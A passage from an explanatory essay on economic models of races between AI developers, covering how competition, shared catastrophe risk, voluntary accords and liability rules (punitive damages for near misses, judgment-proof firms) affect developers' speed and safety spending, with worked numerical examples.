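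These results about knowledge depend on the highest score always winning, however small the lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, lets luck affect the outcome. Cutting corners then brings a less certain reward, and public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover a wide gap between them compete less. The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous. The risk rises when the losers' systems are dangerous too, partly because each team relies on the others' precautions. This is closer to the situation of AI developers, since several have powerful systems in use at once.

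### More firms, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. The winner takes a large prize, but a catastrophe harms every firm.

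If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, and the risk rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, AGI's expected value to them turns from positive to negative, but they still race.

A hypothetical example, much simpler than a real industry, shows how this can happen. The first firm to build AGI wins $100 billion if it does so safely, but a catastrophe costs each firm $100 billion. A firm's chance of being first is proportional to its spending on speed, and the chance of catastrophe equals the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed. The firms have equal shares of a fixed pool of resources. If they spent the whole pool on speed, AGI would arrive after four months on average. They discount future gains and losses at 10 per cent a year, and each spends on speed whatever amount is best for itself, given what the others do.

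| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected result when AGI arrives | Chance of catastrophe if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.0% | $18 billion gain | 20.6% |
| 3 | 25.0% | Nothing | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.9% | $9 billion loss | 27.1% |
| 5 | 28.1% | $14 billion loss | 28.3% |

With more rivals, a firm that slows down is more likely to lose the prize to one of them, and it still faces the danger from their systems. Each firm therefore chooses to go faster, and when there are more than three firms, they all expect to lose by racing. Leaving the race would not help. If one of the five firms left and took its resources with it, the other four would still create a 26.9 per cent chance of catastrophe. The firm that left would expect to lose $27 billion instead of $14 billion, because it would have given up its chance of the prize. Dziuda told the Harris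 School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well "hope to be the one that wins".

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same turning point in the effect of resources. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the risk of catastrophe below the critical number of firms and increase it above. The effect is small in the example. A firm that slows down accepts a slightly longer race. Extra resources bring the end of the race closer, so its expected result, good or bad, counts for more today. With two firms that result is a gain, so staying in the race becomes more valuable and each firm can put more into safety. With five firms it is a loss, so staying in the race becomes worse and each firm tries harder to win at once.

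A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few developers more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But the turning point in the example depends entirely on its figures, and nobody knows which side of it the real industry is on.

Researchers also disagree about whether every extra firm adds danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that it does in a model with illustrative figures. With two developers, each puts 11 per cent of its computing into research on stronger models. With three, the share is 50 per cent, and with four it is 95 per cent, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 and then to 81 per cent. When Gan instead assumes that each extra developer adds a fixed danger, developers may put less into such research as their number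 grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Polborn (2025), using a different model, found that the danger arises once there are two competitors but that further ones make everyone less reckless. The case for having one developer rather than two is therefore stronger than the case for having four rather than five.

### Why firms may ask for common rules

A firm that would lose by slowing down alone may gain if everyone has to slow down. Suppose a rule limited the five firms in the example to spending 10 per cent of their resources on speed. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 10 per cent, and each firm would expect to gain $8 billion instead of losing $14 billion when AGI arrived, though AGI would take more than three years on average instead of about 14 months. But a voluntary promise to do the same would fail, since any firm that expected the others to keep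 it would gain by spending more on speed.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, the dean of the Harris School, concludes that companies calling for regulation need not be acting only from public spirit, because a common rule also relieves each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company that asks for a law while it expands may therefore want relief from the race as well as protection from its rivals' systems, although this does not show that any particular executive is sincere. Established firms could also benefit from a law that is expensive to comply with, because it could keep out new competitors even if it did nothing for safety.

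To stop the race, a rule has to limit whatever the firms compete on. In Gan's model, if a rule makes all three developers raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing but doesn't limit their speed, they put the remaining 75 per cent into research on stronger models. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, whereas a common limit on that research could bring it down to 6 per cent. Gan applies this to the voluntary accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so he expects the race to continue.

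It is less clear whether one firm can start a slowdown. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm makes a believable commitment to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can gain. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. If one of three evenly matched developers slows down slightly, the other two do the same only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

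### When the cost of catastrophe drops out

The firms in these models still have some reason to be careful, because their own choices affect the danger. Tan describes a race in which even that reason disappears. He writes about two states, but the same argument applies to two companies. Each can deploy a powerful AI first or wait while the other does so, and the game ends once one has deployed.

Let V be the prize, π the chance that the system is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D what each firm loses in a catastrophe. If the winner takes the whole prize, the two payoffs are:

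Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when the firm subtracts one from the other. The advantage of deploying first is therefore πV − I, however large D is.

Suppose the prize is $500 billion, deployment costs $40 billion and the system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whichever firm deploys it.

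| Loss to each firm in a catastrophe | Expected result of deploying first | Expected result of waiting while the rival deploys | Advantage of deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +$360 billion | $0 | $360 billion |
| $2 trillion | −$40 billion | −$400 billion | $360 billion |
| $4 trillion | −$440 billion | −$800 billion | $360 billion |

If a catastrophe would cost each of two firms $2 trillion, both would be better off if neither deployed. But a firm that is certain its rival is about to deploy will deploy first, because it expects to lose $40 billion by doing so and $400 billion by waiting. It would do this for any prize above $50 billion, though deployment is profitable in itself only above $550 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a catastrophe to $4 trillion raises the upper end to $1.05 trillion but leaves the lower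 end at $50 billion.

Tan concludes that the region in which firms deploy at an expected loss grows with the danger. The firms still deploy at the same point, but a greater danger gives more of those deployments a negative expected value.

The danger gives a firm more reason to deploy first if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose the rival's system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the firm's own has 20 per cent. At the $2 trillion loss, waiting costs the firm $600 billion, and the advantage of going first rises to $560 billion. At the $4 trillion loss, that advantage is $760 billion. Tan calls this increase a "saviour premium". Both firms can believe that they are the safer one, and the more worried firm may then be the quicker to deploy. Tan cites Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as developers who have justified competing in roughly this way.

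### Making the first mover pay, or share

Tan proposes two ways of changing the payoffs. Under **private liability**, a firm would have to post a large sum before deploying and would lose the money if it deployed an unsafe system without independent certification. The firm has to pay in advance because nobody could collect from it after an extinction. Only the firm that deploys first faces this cost, so the cost does not cancel out when a firm compares deploying first with letting a rival do so.

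In the example, a firm with a 20 per cent chance of forfeiting its deposit would no longer want to go first if the deposit exceeded $1.8 trillion. Tan's stricter general rule sets the deposit at twice what each firm would lose, or $4 trillion here, so that a firm deploys only when the prize justifies the expected losses of both. The deposit must cover both losses because the firm's own loss no longer affects its decision. No company could post $4 trillion, and even that sum excludes losses to everyone else. Tan accepts that full deposits are impossible but argues that smaller ones would still discourage some deployments. He thinks they would work best against disasters that society could survive.

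Under **prize-sharing**, the firm that deploys first would have to give its rival part of the proceeds. If they split the prize equally, going first brings no extra revenue and the firm still bears the cost of deployment, so neither has a reason to hurry. In the example, a 45 per cent share for the rival is enough to remove the advantage of going first. With Tan's recommended share of 47.6 per cent, neither firm would rush to deploy until the prize reached $1.05 trillion, which would cover the cost and both firms' expected losses.

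A company can agree to share the winnings without finding trillions of dollars in advance, but its rival has to believe that the winner will pay. That is hard to believe if the winner gains the overwhelming power that Tan assumes. Gan finds that developers would have no lead to race for if they all published their technical discoveries immediately, which they could do before anyone had won. But developers publish late or keep some results to themselves, and either would restore some of the incentive to race.

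### Where the cancellation fails

The cancellation holds only if the firm cannot affect the danger by waiting, which requires that the rival deploy anyway and that its system be just as dangerous. The table shows the advantage of deploying first when one of these conditions changes. The prize, the cost and the 20 per cent chance that the firm's own system causes a catastrophe stay the same. A negative figure means the firm does better by waiting.

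| What happens if the firm waits | Catastrophe costs each firm $2 trillion | Catastrophe costs each firm $4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| The rival certainly deploys, with the same 20% risk | $360 billion | $360 billion |
| The rival certainly deploys, but the delay has cut its risk to 10% | $160 billion | −$40 billion |
| The rival has a 25% chance of deploying, with a 20% risk | $60 billion | −$240 billion |

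If waiting gives safety researchers enough time to halve the risk, the size of the catastrophe affects the firm's decision. The firm still deploys first when it has $2 trillion to lose, but waits when it has $4 trillion to lose. The size also matters if the firm is unsure whether its rival will deploy. With $2 trillion at stake, the firm waits only if the rival's chance of deploying is below 10 per cent. With $4 trillion at stake, it waits if that chance is below 55 per cent. A firm that is almost certain its rival will deploy will race despite nearly any danger.

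Tan's game also ends when one firm deploys, whereas the leading AI developers sell their systems alongside one another. Suppose that each of two systems has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is 20 per cent with one system in use and 36 per cent with both. The first 20 per cent exists whether or not the second firm deploys, so only the additional 16 percentage points affect that firm's decision. They increase its expected loss by $320 billion if a catastrophe would cost it $2 trillion, and by $640 billion if it would cost $4 trillion.

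This is probably the better description of present competition, and the developers in Gan's model behave this way. They take into account only a third of the danger that their own speed adds. When Gan removes the advantage of arriving early, they slow down enough that the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent. The exact figures deserve little confidence, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the developers race at the speed he assumes. But in his model, a race at that speed requires both the prize for arriving early and the developers' neglect of their rivals' losses. Tan's stronger conclusion fits a future system that would give its owner lasting control over everyone else.

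Tan predicts that a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", such as an AI failure that cuts power to hospitals, would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise the firms' estimates of D. That follows if each firm is sure the other will deploy. If they are unsure, a frightening accident can make both wait, and each has more reason to wait if it thinks the other was frightened too.

### When restraint can hold

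*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. Two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the shared risk.

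A country that expects its rival to hold back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating, because it is more likely to be first. It also brings about the cost c. Restraint is therefore stable when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

Suppose that A is $500 billion, B is $100 billion and x is 30 per cent. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra $80 billion before subtracting the shared cost. If that cost is $50 billion, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, and both end up $50 billion worse off than if neither had accelerated. This is a **prisoner's dilemma**. If the cost is $150 billion, neither gains by being the first to accelerate.

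However, even at $150 billion, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too. The rival's acceleration already causes the whole shared cost, so the country gains $80 billion by joining in and adds nothing to the danger. The cost therefore drops out of the country's decision, as it does in Tan's model. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race starts, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will accelerate.

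AI companies may fit that description, but their expectations need not be so fixed. In the example with a shared cost of $150 billion, a player should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 54 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold falls as the shared cost rises, and at $800 billion it is a little over 10 per cent. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a player's own racing makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, a firm that treats its rivals' decisions as fixed would overlook one of the disadvantages of speeding up.

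Restraint becomes even easier if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose that each player's expected loss is $150 billion if one accelerates and $250 billion if both do. A player whose rival has already accelerated would gain $80 billion by following but add $100 billion to its own expected loss, so it would hold back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change in this way.

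The number of rivals becomes a problem when Abraham and colleagues' model is applied to companies. If one racer can cause the whole danger, a developer needs all its rivals to hold back. With four rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all four do so is only 66 per cent. The developer also needs to find out whether the rivals have held back, so Abraham and colleagues stress verification, meaning checks that let each side confirm that the other is keeping to the slower pace.

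## Can the prospect of future profits slow a race?

In the races described so far, each developer makes a single choice, such as whether to accelerate or deploy first. Real developers choose their speed again every month and can see what their rivals release. A developer that speeds up today may provoke a race that costs it money for years, and it may hold back for that reason alone. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when the prospect of such losses is enough to keep two profit-seeking firms at a safe pace without government intervention.

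### Racing, pausing and pacing

In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. The safety line is the level of capability that safety researchers and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the line. Above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Two firms that are both on the line are pacing if they both advance at speed g, which keeps the frontier on the line.

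A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate b. Because a is larger than b, both firms earn more when they advance together. For example, if a is 0.30 and b is 0.20, each firm's profit grows by 30 − 20 = 10 per cent a year when both race. If safety advances half as fast as the firms can (g = 0.5) and both firms slow to that pace, each firm's profit grows by 5 per cent a year.

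The simplest case has a constant hazard rate k above the safety line. With current profit p and discount rate r, the earlier formula for a single firm with growing profit gives each firm's value:

If both race: p/(r + k − (a − b))

If both pace: p/(r − g(a − b))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means that

k ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.10, so both firms are better off pacing once the hazard above the line reaches 5 per cent a year.

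This compares what the firms would earn if they could choose together. It does not show that either firm would keep to the slower pace, or that firms already racing would stop. To find out whether they would, Fudenberg and Koh look for an equilibrium in which each firm's plan is the best reply to the other's from every position that could arise, including those in which one firm leads. They find three regions, which the table shows for firms that start on the safety line with profits of $10 billion a year and discount future profits at 15 per cent.

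| Hazard above the line | Each firm's value if both race | Each firm's value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | $143 billion | $100 billion | Racing only |
| 10% a year | $67 billion | $100 billion | Racing or pacing |
| 20% a year | $40 billion | $100 billion | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

Racing is the only lasting outcome when the hazard is below 5 per cent. A firm that breaks away from a pacing rival sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same danger as if both raced, and it earns at least as much. If firms do better when both race than when both pace, a firm must also do better by breaking away. Above 5 per cent, the threat of pursuit can keep both firms pacing. If either breaks away, the other chases it at full speed, so the first to move faces the danger of a race without gaining a lasting lead.

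Racing can also persist until the hazard reaches (1 − g)a, or 15 per cent in the example. This cutoff is higher because a firm gives up more by slowing alone than by slowing with its rival. If both slow, each loses some of the benefit of its own progress but avoids some of the damage from its rival's, whereas a firm that slows alone still suffers that damage. A leader that expects its rival to race regardless therefore gives up 15 per cent a year of growth by keeping to the safety line, and does so only to avoid a larger hazard.

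Between 5 and 15 per cent, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Both would prefer that they both pace, but neither can make that happen just by slowing down, because its rival may use the time to catch up and then keep racing.

Cooperation between the firms may still be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh show that the two can do better by taking turns to develop above the safety line than by pacing, if a firm's gain from its own progress exceeds its discount rate plus the hazard. The example meets this condition at a hazard of 10 per cent, since the gain of 30 per cent exceeds the discount rate of 15 per cent plus the hazard. Both firms would then expect higher profits from exposing everyone to a danger the firms could have avoided.

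### What makes restraint easier or harder

Restraint is harder for firms whose capability is already above the safety line. That capability remains dangerous during a pause, so the firms would give up growth and still face risk until safety caught up. At a hazard of 10 per cent, the firms in the example would pause together if safety needed less than about 3.2 years to catch up, and keep racing if it needed longer. At 20 per cent, they would accept a pause of up to 5.2 years. A long enough race can therefore leave the firms with no reason to stop.

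A lower discount rate favours pacing only if the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. The worst of the danger then comes later, and a patient firm gives it more weight. With a constant hazard, the discount rate cancels out of the comparison between racing and pacing, because racing raises the growth rate and the hazard by constant amounts from the first day.

Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 1 percentage point for each year that both firms race. A firm that discounts at 15 per cent values this race the same as one with a constant hazard of 6.4 per cent. That is above the 5 per cent cutoff, so pacing can last. For a firm that discounts at 30 per cent, the equivalent constant hazard is only 3.7 per cent, so racing is the only lasting outcome. Pacing can last only if the discount rate is below about 21 per cent. As with a single firm, a long horizon encourages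 care, but it does not guarantee restraint, because racing is also an equilibrium at 15 per cent.

Faster progress on safety also favours pacing, because firms that keep to the line then give up less growth. But it may not end a race. When safety advances almost as fast as the firms, a racing firm outruns it only slowly, so the danger builds slowly and slowing down removes little of it. If the hazard rises half as steeply with the distance above the line as in the last example, and the discount rate is 15 per cent, racing remains an equilibrium however close the speed of safety comes to the firms' top speed. If a government paid for more safety research, pacing might become possible, but the firms might still race because each expected the other to.

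Secrecy weakens restraint because it delays the rival's response. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose new models become visible, begin to earn money and begin to create danger only some time after they are built. A firm can then race in secret while its rival advances only as fast as safety does. If the lag is a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the racing firm is half a year's full-speed progress ahead when its rival finds out. The rival can start racing too, but it cannot erase that lead, which keeps raising the first firm's profits until a disaster occurs.

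In the example, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 5.5 per cent only if the lag is no more than about six months. The limit rises to about a year at 6 per cent and nearly six years at 10 per cent. Above 15 per cent, firms can sustain pacing with any lag because they would gain nothing by racing in secret. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the hazard is barely high enough to justify restraint. These times depend on the invented growth rates. If everything in the industry moved ten times faster, the tolerable lags would be a tenth as long.

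Developers could shorten the lag by letting outsiders see their internal models. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of an embedded evaluator, an organisation such as METR that works inside a developer and tracks its unreleased systems. An evaluator would encourage restraint only if rivals learned enough from it to respond. If it reported dangerous behaviour only to the developer, it might make the models safer, but it would not reassure competitors about how fast the developer was moving.

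The model leaves out several features of the AI industry. It has only two firms, progress costs them nothing, and safety improves at the same rate whatever they spend on it. Their discount rate must also exceed the growth rate of their profits when both race, or the present value of those profits would be infinite. No ordinary discount rate exceeds the recent growth rate of AI revenue, although that growth cannot last forever. The most doubtful assumption is that everyone can see where the safety line is. If two developers disagree about how capable a model can safely be, one may think it is pacing while the other sees it as racing and responds.

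### How much slower would a common rule be?

Gan models how much longer AI takeoff would last if developers agreed on a pace instead of racing. He defines takeoff as the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the model's three developers race, with half of their computing going into research on stronger models, takeoff lasts 18 months. When they follow a common rule that sets the research share at the level best for them as a group, it lasts 69 months.

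The common rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 5.8 per cent, or to 4.1 per cent if every developer also puts 25 per cent of its computing into safety research. The rule helps because it slows capability advances, giving safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive. If they learned nothing during the delay, slowing down would only prolong exposure to models already in use, and developers would not slow down even under a common rule.

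Gan explains the gap by asking how much danger a month's delay has to remove before a developer will accept it. He measures danger as the sum of the monthly hazard rates over the whole period. Under the common rule, the developers accept another month's delay if it lowers that sum by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is what they lose by receiving their profits a month later. A developer acting alone bears the full cost of its own delay but counts only a third of the reduction in danger, so the delay has to remove 0.75 points. The contest for the commercial prize adds 7.5 points, because a developer that arrives later is less likely to win. A racing developer therefore refuses a month's delay unless it would remove about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as the common rule requires.

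How much of the extra danger the contest explains depends on whether one removes the contest before or after making each developer count all the danger that its own research creates. Gan repeats the calculation for a race with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. The table shows the contest's share of the difference between that chance and the chance under the common rule.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
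|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to any reason for speed, including the prize. Developers would put 3.1 per cent of their computing into stronger models if only the neglect were removed, and 0.33 per cent if only the contest were removed. Either change would slow them greatly, so neither cause alone explains why they put in 50 per cent. At the lower level of danger, neglect of other developers' losses explains more than the contest does on average.

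One developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all three. The table shows what happens when one developer cuts the share of its computing that goes into stronger models and the other two respond.

| Restrained developer's share | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had to make the same cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
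| 0.06%, as under the common rule | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a developer that almost stops its research achieves only 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Its rivals slow down too, but they still produce most of the danger. Gan also finds that a voluntary promise by all three to follow the common rule would fail, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan's pessimism is partly due to how he models the race. Each developer chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period, so nobody can slow down to reward a careful rival or speed up to punish one that cheats. These responses sustain pacing between the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A promise might therefore hold better than Gan's figures suggest if developers can watch each other closely, though his result is probably closer to the truth if they can't.

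### A scenario with contestable inputs

Gan describes his figures as a scenario, so they are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest to match an assumed speed, so the model cannot show that real developers compete that strongly.

The developers in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period and receive their whole reward at the end, if no catastrophe has occurred. For actual developers, revenue could lead to less research, because computing that serves customers cannot train the next model, or to more, because customers pay more for better models. Gan also fixes the amount of safety research because the model leaves out revenue. If serving customers brought in nothing, a developer free to choose would move all the computing used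 for it into safety, which no company that relies on revenue to pay its bills would do.

The slow path also relies on an awkward assumption, that computing capacity doubles every six months whatever the developers do. Under the common rule, developers put only 0.06 per cent of their computing into stronger models. Progress continues because capacity grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months, so by the end that share is more than all the computing each developer had at the start. It is hard to see who would pay for such growth if models improved that slowly. When Gan instead limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 47 per cent.

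If a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months, the calibration fails, meaning that no strength of contest would make the developers race at the assumed speed. The same total danger then falls within fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and a developer has more reason to get through the period quickly. When Gan keeps the original strength of contest, takeoffs of 9 or 12 months produce an even faster race, in which developers put 95 per cent of their computing into stronger models.

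The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because impatience and neglect of others' losses are then enough to push developers beyond the assumed speed even without the contest. This is a serious limitation because, as Gan notes, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. He argues that the figure in his model should be higher, since that figure applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens.

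Finally, the calibration fails if more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from using models of a given capability rather than building stronger ones. Gan assumes an even split. Delay helps less when use is the main danger, because each dangerous model runs for longer in a slower takeoff. In that case, a rule that slowed research but not deployment would address the smaller part of the danger.

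### The White House Accord

These models can help assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that six companies signed in September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its AI models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team is to check that the controls work, an independent outsider is to assess them too, and an independent board committee is to oversee the results.

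The accord's text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies agreed on milestones on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to have met by then to review compliance. None of these milestones concerns the speed of development.

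Gan expects no slowdown from the accord, but the accord may still lower the danger by improving safety work. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 66 per cent. It would fall to 63 per cent if the developers did not change speed, but they would raise the share of computing that goes into stronger models from 50 to 61 per cent, because each month of delay would now protect them from less danger. A law that made the four layers compulsory would not change this, since each company could still choose its speed.

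The accord might affect speed indirectly if it let companies see one another's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when companies see that progress sooner. The accord's auditors will look at the systems that monitor unreleased models, but their task is to assess whether the controls work, and Gan points out that nobody has to publish the results. Rivals may therefore learn little about how capable a company's internal models are.

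The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could discuss a common pace of research at those meetings, but an agreement between competitors to slow down raises questions of competition law. Gan thinks the authorities could treat a rule about research speed differently from an agreement on prices or output, though he does not claim that exempting it would be harmless.

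### Why high risk stops one race and not another

Fudenberg and Koh find that a sufficiently high risk rules out perpetual racing, whereas Tan finds that even an enormous shared loss has no effect on when firms deploy. Both assume that a catastrophe hurts both firms equally and that each firm calculates correctly. They disagree because they make different assumptions about what a firm can do once it is ahead.

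In Tan's race the loss doesn't affect a firm's choice, since the firm suffers it whether it deploys or its rival does. The same can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose the two firms in the example are level on the safety line, the hazard above it is 20 per cent, and one of them will race for ever whatever the other does. The second firm is worth $40 billion if it races too and $25 billion if it advances only as fast as safety does. It races, because its rival sets the frontier and it cannot reduce the danger by holding back. A higher hazard would reduce both values, but racing would still be worth more.

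Once the rival was ahead, its own speed would determine the danger. By keeping to the safety line, it would give up 15 per cent a year of growth but avoid a 20 per cent hazard, so it would gain by slowing down while its lead lasted. Racing from every position is therefore not in its interest, and the other firm has no reason to expect it. Fudenberg and Koh add that a firm can pause and rely partly on its rival's wish to survive, because a leader that protects its own profits from disaster also protects its competitor's.

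The leader in Tan's model has no such choice, because the game ends at the first deployment and there is no further development to slow down. Tan also assumes that the rival will accelerate, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on firms being able to make it unprofitable for a rival to do so.

Fudenberg and Koh find that when rivals can see each other's new models only after a lag, joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at every level of hazard, because a firm that slows down cannot make its rival safer or immediately show that it has slowed. Pacing is also an equilibrium if the hazard is high enough, so great danger makes it possible for the firms to avoid a race but does not ensure that they will.

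Today's AI market looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's race, since a company that pauses can start again. It may become more like Tan's if one developer nears a system that would give it lasting control. Tan thinks verification could slow a race during the development phase but would become unstable near the end, when one side might suddenly race ahead.

Expecting such an ending could weaken restraint much earlier, because future profits can restrain a developer only while it expects restraint to preserve them. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can last permanently only if both firms prefer it to joint racing at every later level of capability. If either expects to reach a point where it would prefer racing, the threat of a future race is a weaker deterrent, because that race is coming anyway. Similarly, a manufacturer that knows when it will go out of business has less reason to keep its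 promises in the years before.

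## How much of the loss would fall on the firm and on the people who run it?

In the models of racing and pacing, a developer loses its future profits if a catastrophe occurs. Even if those profits are enormous, they may be a small part of the total damage. The law can increase the developer's share by making it pay for harm to others, but a company can't pay more than it has. The people who run the company may lose even less, particularly if they can sell their shares before the catastrophe.

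### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a firm is judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause, and that such a firm considers harm only up to the amount it could pay. Someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident can lose only $30,000. Similarly, a developer worth $1 trillion that could cause $10 trillion of harm would take at most a tenth of that harm into account.

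Suppose a disaster would cause $10 trillion of harm, of which the developer would bear only $1 trillion. A precaution that lowered the yearly chance of the disaster from 2 to 1 per cent would save everyone together an expected $100 billion a year, but it would save the developer only $10 billion, so the developer would not spend $15 billion a year on it. A precaution that halved the harm to $5 trillion would be worth nothing to the developer, which would still lose $1 trillion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in the magazine Noema that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to limit any further harm.

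Even a tenth is probably too high an estimate of the firm's share. Most of the $1 trillion is expected profits, which a catastrophe might destroy before the victims could collect anything. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that AI start-ups own mainly algorithms and other intangible assets, which tend to lose value in a bankruptcy. Their engineers can also leave, since California does not enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor.

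The firm's incentives also depend on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless, and Shavell shows that this gives a judgment-proof firm more reason to take care. In the example, the developer expects to pay $20 billion a year without the precaution. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces this to $10 billion, saving less than the $15 billion it costs. Under negligence, the precaution reduces it to zero, because a careful firm owes nothing, so the developer would spend the $15 billion.

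This works only if a court knows what proper care is. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his proposals, Weil explains that this is difficult with AI because victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and American courts do not count declining to build or deploy the system as one. He therefore prefers strict liability for some kinds of AI harm. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raised their own insurance costs by more than the added safety was worth.

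Neither rule would work in the worst case, human extinction, because there would be no court and nobody to bring a claim. Lawyers and economists have therefore looked for ways to make developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe occurs.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages, which a court adds to the compensation a victim receives. When an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe, the court would also charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked.

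Suppose careless testing leads to 1,000 small break-ins for every $10 trillion catastrophe. For each break-in, the court would add $10 billion to the damages, which is that break-in's share of the expected harm that nobody could recover after a catastrophe. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay that. With only five break-ins per catastrophe, the added charge would be $2 trillion each time, and the developer would again be judgment-proof.

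Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that the method would not work well if developers expected few warning shots. He also warns that they might learn to prevent small incidents without doing much about large ones. To discourage this, he would tie damages heavily to how much preventing the small incident would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the kind of case he has in mind. A court could establish what happened, but it would also need to know how often such an incident ends in catastrophe. The charge in the example would be $100 billion if the answer is one time in 100, but $1 billion if it is one in 10,000. No evidence available today could show which estimate is closer. A developer facing such a charge would also have a strong reason to keep its near misses quiet.

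American law would have to change first. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that might have happened but did not. Weil thinks legislators are more likely than judges to make these changes. Legislators could also announce the rule in advance, whereas a court has to wait for a case, which may come too late if AI advances quickly.

### Making developers insure

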